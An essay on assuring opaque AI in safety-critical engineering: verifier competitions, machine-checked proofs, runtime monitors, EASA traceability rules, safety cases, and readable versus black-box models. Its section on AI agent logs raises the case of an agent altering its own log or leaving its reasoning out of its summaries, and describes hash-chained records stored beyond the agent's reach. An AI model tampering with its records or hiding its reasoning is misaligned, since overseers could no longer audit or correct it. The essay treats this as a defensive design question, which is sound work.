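Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and an annual competition tracks their progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year, on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results, among others, for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

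| Type of network | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Power flow on a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A tool settles a question by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Three tools settled every ACAS Xu question within a limit of 116 seconds per question, whereas the original solver had taken days on some of them.

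How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The questions about the large image classifier concern small changes to particular pictures, sometimes to a single pixel. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but they use operations that are hard to bound, and the designers of the transformer question set had removed the easy questions. Even the largest network in the competition is far smaller than a frontier language model.

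The power-flow networks are the most similar to the dispatch example. For a range of demands around a known case, the verifier checks whether the network's recommended plan could violate the grid's limits on lines, generators and voltages, or its balance of supply and demand, by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved in 62 cases that this could not happen and found a counterexample in six.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network, but they have no equally quick way to check a tool's report that none exists. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong or unsupported answers in the main part of the competition, including the winner, which lost points once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. No other tool refuted any of them, but the questions' designers had removed most images with known counterexamples,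 so an unreliable verifier could easily go undetected. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Proofs by an opaque author

Software engineers already use proofs of that kind. They write each proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing these proofs is an ideal job for language models. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again, so the model's errors slow the work but don't get through.

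Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years; the proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

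The library proofs build on fuzz tests, in which a program feeds software random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and show that each one exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Random testing could not cover that many inputs. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A user of these libraries can rely on the proofs without knowing how Claude found them, much as the grid operator can rely on the prices.

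The guarantee applies only to those test programs, running on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. A library could still return a wrong result without crashing.

The checker may have faults too, although Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past one. Nine months later, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that a bug in Lean, a widely used proof language, made its checker accept a bogus proof a few lines long. The theorem is true, but a checker with such a bug could also accept a proof of something false. A proof can also leave out software that the program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The tests found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which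 the program needs in order to run but the proof did not cover.

These faults weaken the case for checking answers, but they do not defeat it. Thousands of proofs can share one checker, so many people have a reason to examine it. After repairing a fault, they can recheck all the old proofs. An engineer who finds a fault in a neural network usually cannot recheck its past answers so easily.

### A simple component that takes over

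When a system acts continuously and nobody can prove in advance that every action will be safe, engineers can use runtime assurance. A simple, verified component monitors a complex one and takes over when the complex one is about to exceed safe limits. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

Consider a neural network that drives a truck in a mine. A simple monitor keeps calculating how far the truck would travel before it could stop:

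distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the truck's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow the truck. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.6 seconds and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 6 + 20 = 26 metres. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes immediately if it detects a rock 26 metres ahead. If it applies them when the rock is 20 metres away, the truck will hit the rock even if the brakes work perfectly. The engineers have to verify the monitor, the brakes and the switch between the two controllers, but they don't need to understand how the network works.

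The US Air Force uses the same idea to protect F-16 pilots. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, an automatic system rolls it upright, pulls it up, and then returns control to the pilot. In decision support, a program could screen recommendations before a person sees them. If the black box produced a dispatch plan that would overload a line, the operator would receive a plan from a conventional program instead.

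Runtime assurance depends on having a safe fallback. Stopping is an option for a truck but not for an airliner in flight. The monitor also needs its own reliable information. If the truck's network and its monitor use the same camera and dust covers the lens, neither will detect a rock in the truck's path. Advice can also be poor even when it stays within safe limits. For example, a dispatch plan can respect every limit on the grid and still waste a lot of money.

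### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof establishes only the statement as written. Suppose the power line from generator A can carry only 50 MW, but the problem given to the black box omitted this limit. The cheapest workable plan is 50 MW from each generator, at 2,500 per hour. The proof that no plan costs less than 2,300 is still valid for the original problem, but an operator who followed the original plan would overload the line.

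Experts also write requirements that turn out to be wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later proved acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

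Such errors may be common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for writing verified programs and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the audit supports their argument.

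A specification can also be correct but omit what matters most. In the 2026 competition, the questions about remaining component life include whether small changes in sensor readings change the prediction only slightly, and whether the prediction moves in the right direction as readings get worse. A network that predicted 1,000 hours for every component would pass the first test, and would pass the second if the rule allowed the prediction to stay level. Neither test shows that a bearing will last as long as the network predicts, because no formula defines the right answer.

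### Answers with no cheap check

In blade inspection, the tool's warnings are much easier to check than its decisions not to flag a blade. Suppose it flags 20 blades out of 1,000 as possibly cracked. The shop can test those 20 with ultrasound and find out which warnings were right. But any crack the tool missed is among the other 980. To check those too, the shop would have to test every blade, so the tool would save no work.

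Checking each answer may affect how regulators treat a tool. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that AI tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification, which means showing that a tool is fit for its job. EASA wants organisations that rely on unverified outputs in safety-related work to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A shop that tested only the flagged blades would probably not meet the verification condition, because it would be relying on the tool for the rest. The paper describes EASA's approach and is not a binding rule, and "may" leaves room for exceptions. EASA also has other requirements for AI, which are part of the case for a complete record.

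Predictions about the future are harder still. Suppose an ultrasonic test confirms a small crack in a steel girder, and an AI system predicts that the crack will stay harmless for two years. An engineer can make a separate estimate with a standard formula, Paris's law:

growth per load cycle = C × (ΔK)ᵐ

ΔK describes how much the stress at the tip of the crack varies in each load cycle, and C and m are constants that laboratories measure for each material. For many steels m is about 3, so if traffic stresses the girder 20 percent more than the engineer assumed, the crack grows about 73 percent faster (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

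The engineer's result is therefore a second prediction, also based on uncertain inputs. If it agrees with the AI system's, that is some reassurance, but both may depend on the same wrong traffic figures. The owner has to decide whether to close the bridge before anyone can know whether the crack will stay harmless. The owner could keep the bridge open and have the crack measured every three months. This would not verify the two-year prediction, but it would give the owner a chance to discover that the prediction was wrong before the girder failed.

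## The case for a complete record: traceability in aviation and nuclear regulation

The owner of the cracked girder has to act on a prediction that nobody can yet check. Aviation and nuclear regulators have dealt with such decisions for decades, usually by demanding records. Someone who wasn't there when engineers built a system should be able to trace its behaviour back to a requirement, a test and a named person. People who hold this view want an outsider to be able to find out what the system was for, what it learned from, and who decided that it was good enough. They don't insist that the model be readable, but they want more than a good test score.

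### From a requirement to a line of code

Developers of conventional airliner software keep such a record under a standard known as DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. For example, an aircraft may have to warn its pilots when an engine's oil temperature is above 120 °C and its oil pressure is below 2 bar. The developers write this down as a requirement, break it into more detailed ones, and link each of those to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links from requirements to code to find missing functions, and from code to requirements to find code that does something nobody asked for, which the developers have to justify or remove.

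For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision makes a difference by itself. Three tests are enough for the oil warning:

| Oil hotter than 120 °C | Pressure below 2 bar | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Warning |
| Yes | No | No warning |
| No | Yes | No warning |

The first and second tests differ only in pressure, and the first and third differ only in temperature. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the program would fail the last two tests. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

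### How a neural network breaks the link

The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies numbers by weights, adds the results, turns negative totals into zero, and repeats. A reviewer can link every line to a requirement to do this arithmetic, and a test with one thermal image may run every line. But neither the links nor the test shows how the network treats a crack, because that depends on the weights, which no programmer wrote.

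*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes machine learning as a way to infer complex functions from data instead of coding them from requirements. A developer can still write "find cracks longer than two millimetres" as a high-level requirement, but cannot break it down into a rule for each weight. The labelled training images take the place of the detailed requirements. If 1 percent of 20,000 images have the wrong label, the developers have in effect written 200 false requirements that reading the code would not reveal.

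EASA told the Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that a learned model's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. Changes to a learned model are also harder to contain. A programmer who raises the oil limit to 125 °C edits one line and knows which tests to repeat, but retraining a network for a new paint can alter every weight, including the ones that made it work on the old paint.

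### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear operators have long written them. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, a public inquiry led Britain to require safety cases for offshore installations too.

The writer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. For the blade tool, the main claim might be that the shop can rely on it to choose which blades need an ultrasonic test. One supporting claim is that the tool finds at least 99 percent of cracks, and the evidence is a test in which it missed none of 299 cracked blades. Another is that the blades in the shop resemble those in the test. If the shop changes its paint, the second claim loses its support. The test result is still true,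 but it no longer justifies relying on the tool, and anyone who reads the argument can see why.

A safety case can use a readable model, a test record or an independent check of each answer as evidence. This flexibility suits machine learning, for which regulators have no settled checklist. It also lets the company seeking approval choose which argument to make.

### Learning assurance before explanation

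Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in 2024, gives the most detailed guidance on such a record for machine learning and is the basis of EASA's current proposals. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA instead draws a W, in which developers gather data, train a model and test it, then convert it to run on the real equipment and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

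Developers have to specify how accurate the data labels must be, where the data come from, and how independent the test data are from the training data. They also have to show that the data cover the operating domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Suppose the risk of corrosion depends on six conditions, such as humidity and temperature, and the developers split each into five ranges. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. A hundred thousand records would average about six per box, but aircraft fly the same routes repeatedly, so many boxes would be empty. The developers would have to find more data or narrow the operating domain to exclude the combinations of conditions that lack data.

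Training also produces requirements that nobody set at the start. For example, the developers might find that the model does badly when an aircraft's washing history is incomplete, and drop those aircraft from the data. The tool now needs complete washing records, a requirement the airline never set. EASA calls this a derived requirement and accepts that developers cannot always trace one to a higher-level requirement. They must instead document their justification for it and report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

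EASA considers learning assurance a prerequisite for explaining a model. If clerks had attached a third of the corrosion findings in the training data to the wrong aircraft, a faithful explanation would describe how the model reproduces their errors. But EASA also concedes that learning assurance may not make the inside of a neural network transparent enough, so it sets separate objectives for explanation. Where no one can make the model transparent enough to meet all the objectives, EASA asks developers to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

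Under Issue 2, EASA compensates for now by not accepting learned components at the two most critical levels of aircraft software.

Developers need the record to tell which evidence still applies after a change. If they move an approved model to a new computer, EASA expects them to repeat the work on implementation, but they can keep the evidence about training. If they use the same model for a new purpose, they have to revisit nearly everything.

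### Different explanations for investigators and pilots

EASA divides the people who need explanations into two groups. Developers, authorities and accident investigators want a detailed view of how the model works. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need explanations they can use during the task.

For the second group, the timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. If an AI system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. EASA also counts training as explanation, since a pilot who learned on the ground how the system behaves can work out in the air why it did something. An expert may want less detail than a novice, and anyone who distrusts the system may want more.

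The guidance is least detailed on faithfulness. EASA requires developers to ensure that explanations are valid, but it states this objective in one sentence and suggests no method for meeting it. Developers are left with the hard task of working out how to detect invalid explanations, such as the heatmaps that look the same for an untrained network as for a trained one.

### One corrosion warning and its record

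For the first group, EASA has nine objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. One of its examples, a tool for planning corrosion inspections, shows what they involve. Airlines now look for corrosion at fixed intervals. The tool would instead estimate the risk at each location on each aircraft, using data on where the aircraft has been, the weather there, the de-icing fluids, the cargo (EASA mentions seafood) and the corrosion found on other aircraft.

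Suppose a cargo plane has spent two years carrying seafood from a humid coast. The tool estimates a 60 percent chance of corrosion in the floor beams under the cargo door. The next scheduled inspection is 14 months away, and a maintenance planner has to decide whether to bring it forward.

Long before this warning, the developers should have listed everyone besides the planner who might need an explanation (EXP-01) and why each would need it (EXP-02). One purpose is to find bias left over from training. Inspectors find more corrosion on aircraft they open up more often, so the model may have learned which airlines inspect frequently.

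The developers then choose and document their explanation methods (EXP-03). Some methods explain the model as a whole, for instance by showing how the estimated risk rises with humidity across the fleet. Others explain a single output, such as how much seafood contributed to a particular warning. Most of the methods EASA names are for image networks, so the developers of a corrosion tool would have to look elsewhere.

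The tool must also show how confident it is (EXP-04). The planner can take the 60 percent literally only if about 60 of every 100 past cases with that estimate turned out to be corrosion.

Three further objectives require the tool to monitor its inputs (EXP-05), its outputs (EXP-06) and its confidence (EXP-07). EASA wants the input checks to cover distribution as well as range. A humidity of 85 percent is within the range of the training data, so a range check would pass it. But few aircraft in those data spent every night for two years in air that humid. A distribution check could warn the planner that this freighter is at the edge of the operating domain.

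Finally, the system has to save the results of this monitoring (EXP-08), along with whatever people would need later to explain its behaviour and its dealings with the user (EXP-09). The entry for this warning might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Floor beams under the cargo door |
| Model version | 3.2, with a link to its training data and test report |
| Inputs | Routes, weather, de-icing, cargo and washing records for two years |
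| Output | 60 percent risk of corrosion |
| Monitoring | Humidity unusual compared with training data |
| Planner's decision | Keep the scheduled date |
| Planner's reason | No hangar space until spring |

If a mechanic finds a badly corroded beam a year later, an investigator can see from the entry that the tool gave a warning and why the planner waited. If the tool had instead estimated a low risk and reported nothing unusual about the humidity, the investigator would look for a fault in the model and its monitoring. Without the entry, nobody could tell which of these failures had occurred.

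When the tool estimates a low risk and the planner postpones an inspection, even a complete log has no finding to check that estimate against. To learn what the tool misses, the airline would have to keep inspecting a random sample of low-risk aircraft on the old schedule.

### What is binding now

Very little of this is law yet. EASA can refer to Issue 2 in individual certification projects, but says the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with specifications for trustworthy AI that would apply across aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will connect these specifications to the existing rules for each part of the industry. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but EASA did not include it in the recent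 work it listed in September.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the responsible person may be far away or absent.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, describes uncertainty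 about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The written requirements of the EU's AI Act go further. High-risk systems must log events automatically throughout their lives, and suppliers must give users enough information to interpret the output. The design must also let people understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. But in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, largely because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready.

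| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 | Proposals |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft |
| AI Act, Article 108 on aviation | Applies since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for listed uses, including safety components in electricity supply | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

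Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk duties into account when it writes aviation rules. It does not impose them directly on airlines or aircraft makers, so any duty to keep a log for the corrosion tool would come from aviation law. The July amendment moved factory machinery to a similar arrangement, with AI requirements for machinery due by August 2028.

The delay may last beyond the official dates. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling units of the same model. A private grid company could therefore buy an opaque tool in November 2027 and run it for years without these records. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change. Suppliers also lack standards to work to. European Parliament Research's *AI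 Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for the high-risk duties, on quality management.

### Nuclear regulators and the consequences of failure

A British nuclear site licence requires the operator to keep records that demonstrate compliance, normally for 30 years. For software that a plant's safety depends on, the regulator expects two separate kinds of evidence. The developers have to show that they followed good practice at every stage, and people who did not build the software have to examine and test the finished product, so development records alone are not enough.

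In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US set out joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise matching scrutiny to how serious a failure would be and how autonomous the system is. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency found in its RegLab report that explainability alone is insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences.

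The two documents fit together, as an example with reactor welds shows. Suppose two plants use the same AI model to examine ultrasonic scans of the welds. In the first plant, the tool puts the most suspicious scans first and a specialist still reads all of them. A heatmap may be enough there, because the specialist will see every weld even if the heatmap is unfaithful. In the second plant, the tool clears 90 percent of the scans and the specialist reads only the rest. Explanations of the cleared scans would not help, because nobody looks at those scans. This plant needs evidence about how many flaws the tool misses, and probably another safeguard in case it misses one. The two plants need different evidence because the tool's errors have different consequences in each.

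The joint principles are general and do not specify how much evidence is enough. EASA's objectives specify in much more detail what to record, but they were written for aviation. An operator who wanted to use AI in a reactor today would have to base most of its case on existing nuclear rules and defend it to the regulator.

### The engineer who signs

Records also matter to engineers who sign inspection reports or designs, because by signing they assure others that they are competent, have judged the matter and can give reasons. A score of 0.97 is a better reason if the engineer can add that the tool found 299 of 299 cracks in blades of this alloy, that this blade is within the tool's operating domain, and that the shop is using the version that passed the test. The engineer needs records to support these statements, but does not need to understand the network.

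The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans whose preparation they did not direct and control. Its ethics board applied this rule to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer had used an AI drafting tool and only briefly checked the resulting plans, which had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by not reviewing the plans properly, though it did not object to the tool itself.

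That case was easy because a competent engineer could have found the errors by reading the plans. An inspector examining a faint spot on a fan blade may not be able to tell whether the tool is right, however carefully they look. They also cannot read thousands of pages of learning assurance documents before each signature.

Engineers already have a way to sign for work that depends on things they can't check. The mill tests the steel for the designer of a bridge. It stamps a number on each batch and issues a certificate with that number, so anyone can trace a beam to its test. Each person signs only for what they checked, and the records connect the signatures. An AI tool could work the same way. The developer would sign for the training data and tests, the authority for approving the tool, and the inspector for using it within its limits and looking at the blade.

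Responsibility is shared only if someone other than the inspector accepts part of it. EASA regards responsibility as unchanged when AI only assists people or works with them under their oversight, and in its damage-detection example the inspector still makes the final decision and signs. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over. A log could make this worse if it recorded every click by the inspector but nothing about how the vendor chose the training images. It would protect the inspector if it also showed that the tool had given no sign that it was outside its operating domain.

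### A thorough record of an unsafe aircraft

A system can be dangerous even when its safety file is complete. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It left 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The people who prepared it had also assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years.

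The Nimrod documents had flaws on the page that a careful reader could have objected to. Flaws in a machine-learning record can be harder to see. The developers of the blade tool could document every image, keep the test data separate, and measure performance on each kind of paint, and their file would be complete and consistent even if the labels repeated past inspectors' mistakes. Traceability would let an investigator find those labels after an accident, but somebody would have to suspect them to find them beforehand.

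Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies software accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of blindness, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe. A regulator can do some of this by paying an independent team to look for flaws in the argument. Britain expects something similar as the second kind of evidence for nuclear software. The team needs the full record, so reading the file more critically is a better response to the danger that it misleads than keeping less.

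### Logs that nobody can read

AI agents create a different problem because their records can be accurate but too long to use. An agent works through a task in many steps, often with a language model choosing each one, and uses other software along the way. Suppose an airline asks an agent to plan a month of maintenance for 50 aircraft, and the agent takes 200 steps for each aircraft. If every step produces 150 words of log, the record has 1.5 million words. An engineer reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 100 hours to read it.

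Reading a sample does not help much when errors are few. If three of the 10,000 steps contain a serious mistake, an engineer who reads a random 5 percent has a 14 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95³). For a 95 percent chance, the engineer would have to read about 63 percent of the log.

The airline can do better by deciding in advance which steps matter. Most steps only look something up. A simple program can pick out the ones that postpone an inspection, change a limit or switch off a monitor, and hold each one until a person approves it. This works for dangers the airline thought of. A mistake in an ordinary lookup, such as reading the record of the wrong aircraft, could still go unnoticed and lead to a plan that looks reasonable. A second AI model could read the whole log, but it might misread the same record in the same way.

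The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for a complete record. Young found that final answers often leave out influences that appear in the reasoning, and a model may not write its reasoning down at all. A log of actions can show that the agent postponed an inspection at 14:05 without showing why.

An agent with access to its own log could also change it, by accident or otherwise. One protection is to give each entry a short code that a computer calculates from that entry and the code before it:

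codeₙ = H(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

Each entry in the record has a code computed from the entry and the previous code using a hash function, H, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If anyone alters an entry, its code and all later codes no longer match. The AI agent could recalculate them all, so the airline has to keep copies of the codes where the agent cannot reach them. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning was not written with such agents in mind, but it notes that a separate recording system is often preferable.

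Records also have to connect agents to people. Suppose a planner tells one agent to reduce the time aircraft spend on the ground. That agent asks a second one to find inspections that could wait, and the second tells a third to move the dates. Each log contains a valid request from another agent. Unless every request refers to the planner's original instruction and its limits, an investigator can follow the whole chain without learning whether anyone had agreed to postpone an inspection.

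## Does a readable model predict less accurately?

A company can keep equally thorough records of a readable model and a black box, so record-keeping is not a reason to choose one over the other. The choice depends largely on whether the readable model makes more mistakes, and many people assume it does. The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest (a black box that averages many decision trees), wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods".

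Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less accurately. She criticizes a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows the most explainable methods as the least accurate. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. But her claim is mainly about tables whose columns already mean something, such as the age of a cable. She accepts that deep networks have brought large gains on images, though she thinks builders can make them interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

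### Many models that are about equally good

Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses this observation to argue against Breiman's belief in a trade-off. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's error. A large set is likely to contain a simple model.

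The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that they depend partly on chance or on things nobody recorded. Suppose a perfect rule identifies the pumps that ought to fail, but chance reverses the outcome for a fraction q of all pumps. A simple model disagrees with the perfect rule on a fraction d of them. If the reversals are equally common everywhere, the simple model's error rate is

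q(1 − d) + (1 − q)d = q + (1 − 2q)d

For a simple model that disagrees with the perfect rule on 5 percent of pumps, this gives:

| Outcomes reversed by chance | Errors of the perfect rule | Errors of the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% | 41% |

With a tolerance of one percentage point and no noise, a model has to agree with the perfect rule on 99 percent of pumps to belong to the Rashomon set. With 40 percent noise, 95 percent agreement is enough, so the set includes many more models.

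*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova and colleagues, describes how analysts respond to noisy data. Noise makes it easier for a complex model to fit chance patterns in the training data, so the model does worse on new cases. Analysts therefore allow only simpler models, and a larger fraction of those perform nearly as well as the best available.

None of this guarantees that a good simple model exists. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that one exists, but only under certain assumptions, and Rudin's version requires that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. A few smooth curves may well approximate how a transformer's risk of failure depends on its measurements, but no short formula over pixel values will approximate a network that finds cracks.

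Rudin attributes the success of deep networks on images to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Thermal images are noisier because the same faint spot could be a crack or a paint flaw. The argument that simple models can match complex ones on noisy data still fails for blade images, mainly because the simple models cannot approximate the complex ones, however noisy the labels are.

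### Comparisons on tables

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp found a readable model could be used without losing accuracy for almost 70 percent of the datasets they tested. They used 90 tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. On each one, they compared the best of several small models (decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with at most seven parts) with the best of several black boxes, including random forests and neural networks.

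The study's own figures are less favourable to readable models. The best readable model equalled or beat the best black box on only 31 percent of the tables and scored lower on the other 69 percent. The article seems either to have reversed the figure or to have counted small losses as ties. Most of the differences were small, but a few were very large. The differences also tended to be smaller on noisier tables, as the Rashomon argument predicts.

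Both sides of that comparison were fairly weak. The readable models did not include additive models, which fit a curve to each input, and the neural networks had only one hidden layer. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed published comparisons of the two on tables of real data and found neither consistently better. Networks tended to do better when the tables were larger or had more inputs, but their advantage narrowed over time.

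Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables with other flaws. Their readable model was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include joint terms for pairs of inputs. They compared it with black boxes such as LightGBM, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees.

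The benchmark is still running, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports its rankings as of late October 2026. The Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess, predict how often one model will beat another.

| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against EBM | Average error reduction still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
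| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

Elo counts wins regardless of their size, which the last column measures. On an average dataset, the best method's error was 20.6 percent lower than EBM's and 17.1 percent lower than LightGBM's, so an engineer who replaced an additive model with boosted trees would usually gain little. The figures for EBM, LightGBM and the linear model come from versions that combine many different settings. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM had nearly equal Elo ratings, at 1,192 and 1,184.

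The larger gap is between EBM and the foundation models for tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that these models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks within about a year. Developers pretrain them on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The user then gives the model a table of past cases and a new case, and it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. An engineer who uses one on pump records gets no curves or weights fitted to those pumps, so there is even less to read than in an ordinary black box.

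Because of these models, insisting on readability now means giving up more accuracy. In the 2025 rankings, the top model's expected win rate against EBM was about 83 percent of tables, compared with 98 percent now. EBM's disadvantage is also clearer in predicting quantities, a common task in engineering. On the 13 tables of that kind, the average reduction in error still possible was 16.4 percent for EBM, 10.6 percent for LightGBM and 0.7 percent for Kumo-Tabular.

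### Trucks, cables, concrete and hazelnut spread

Averages over 51 tables hide how much the gap varies from task to task. Erickson and colleagues give separate results for each table, including these from 2025:

| Task | Linear model | EBM | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an airfoil, typical error in decibels | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |
| Strength of concrete, typical error in megapascals | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.12 |
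| Contaminants in hazelnut spread, ranking errors per 1,000 pairs | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| Borrowers who fall seriously behind, ranking errors per 1,000 pairs | 159 | 135 | 133 |

A ranking error means that, given one jar with a contaminant and one without, the model rates the clean jar as more suspicious. (Researchers usually report the share of correct rankings, called the AUC.)

The results mostly fit Rudin's account of noise. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that are missing from the data, and the additive model predicts repayment about as well as any other model. How loud an airfoil is in a wind tunnel depends closely on its size, its angle and the speed of the air. These factors interact, so a model that mostly adds up separate curves misses a good deal. Concrete strength is a partial exception because it also depends on physics, but the additive model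 is worse by only 0.25 megapascals, which is less than the variation between test runs.

The hazelnut test has the inputs closest to raw signals of the four, because they are readings from microwave sensors. On this test, EBM made three times as many ranking errors as the best black box. A factory that screens jars this way would have good reason to choose the black box.

Maintenance records look more like the loan data. One table in the benchmark covers air pressure system failures in trucks, with 170 inputs for each of 76,000 cases. A linear model misranked 11 of every 1,000 pairs, and the best black boxes misranked 7. In New York, Rudin's team found that boosted trees and other complex methods predicted manhole fires no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the grid data.

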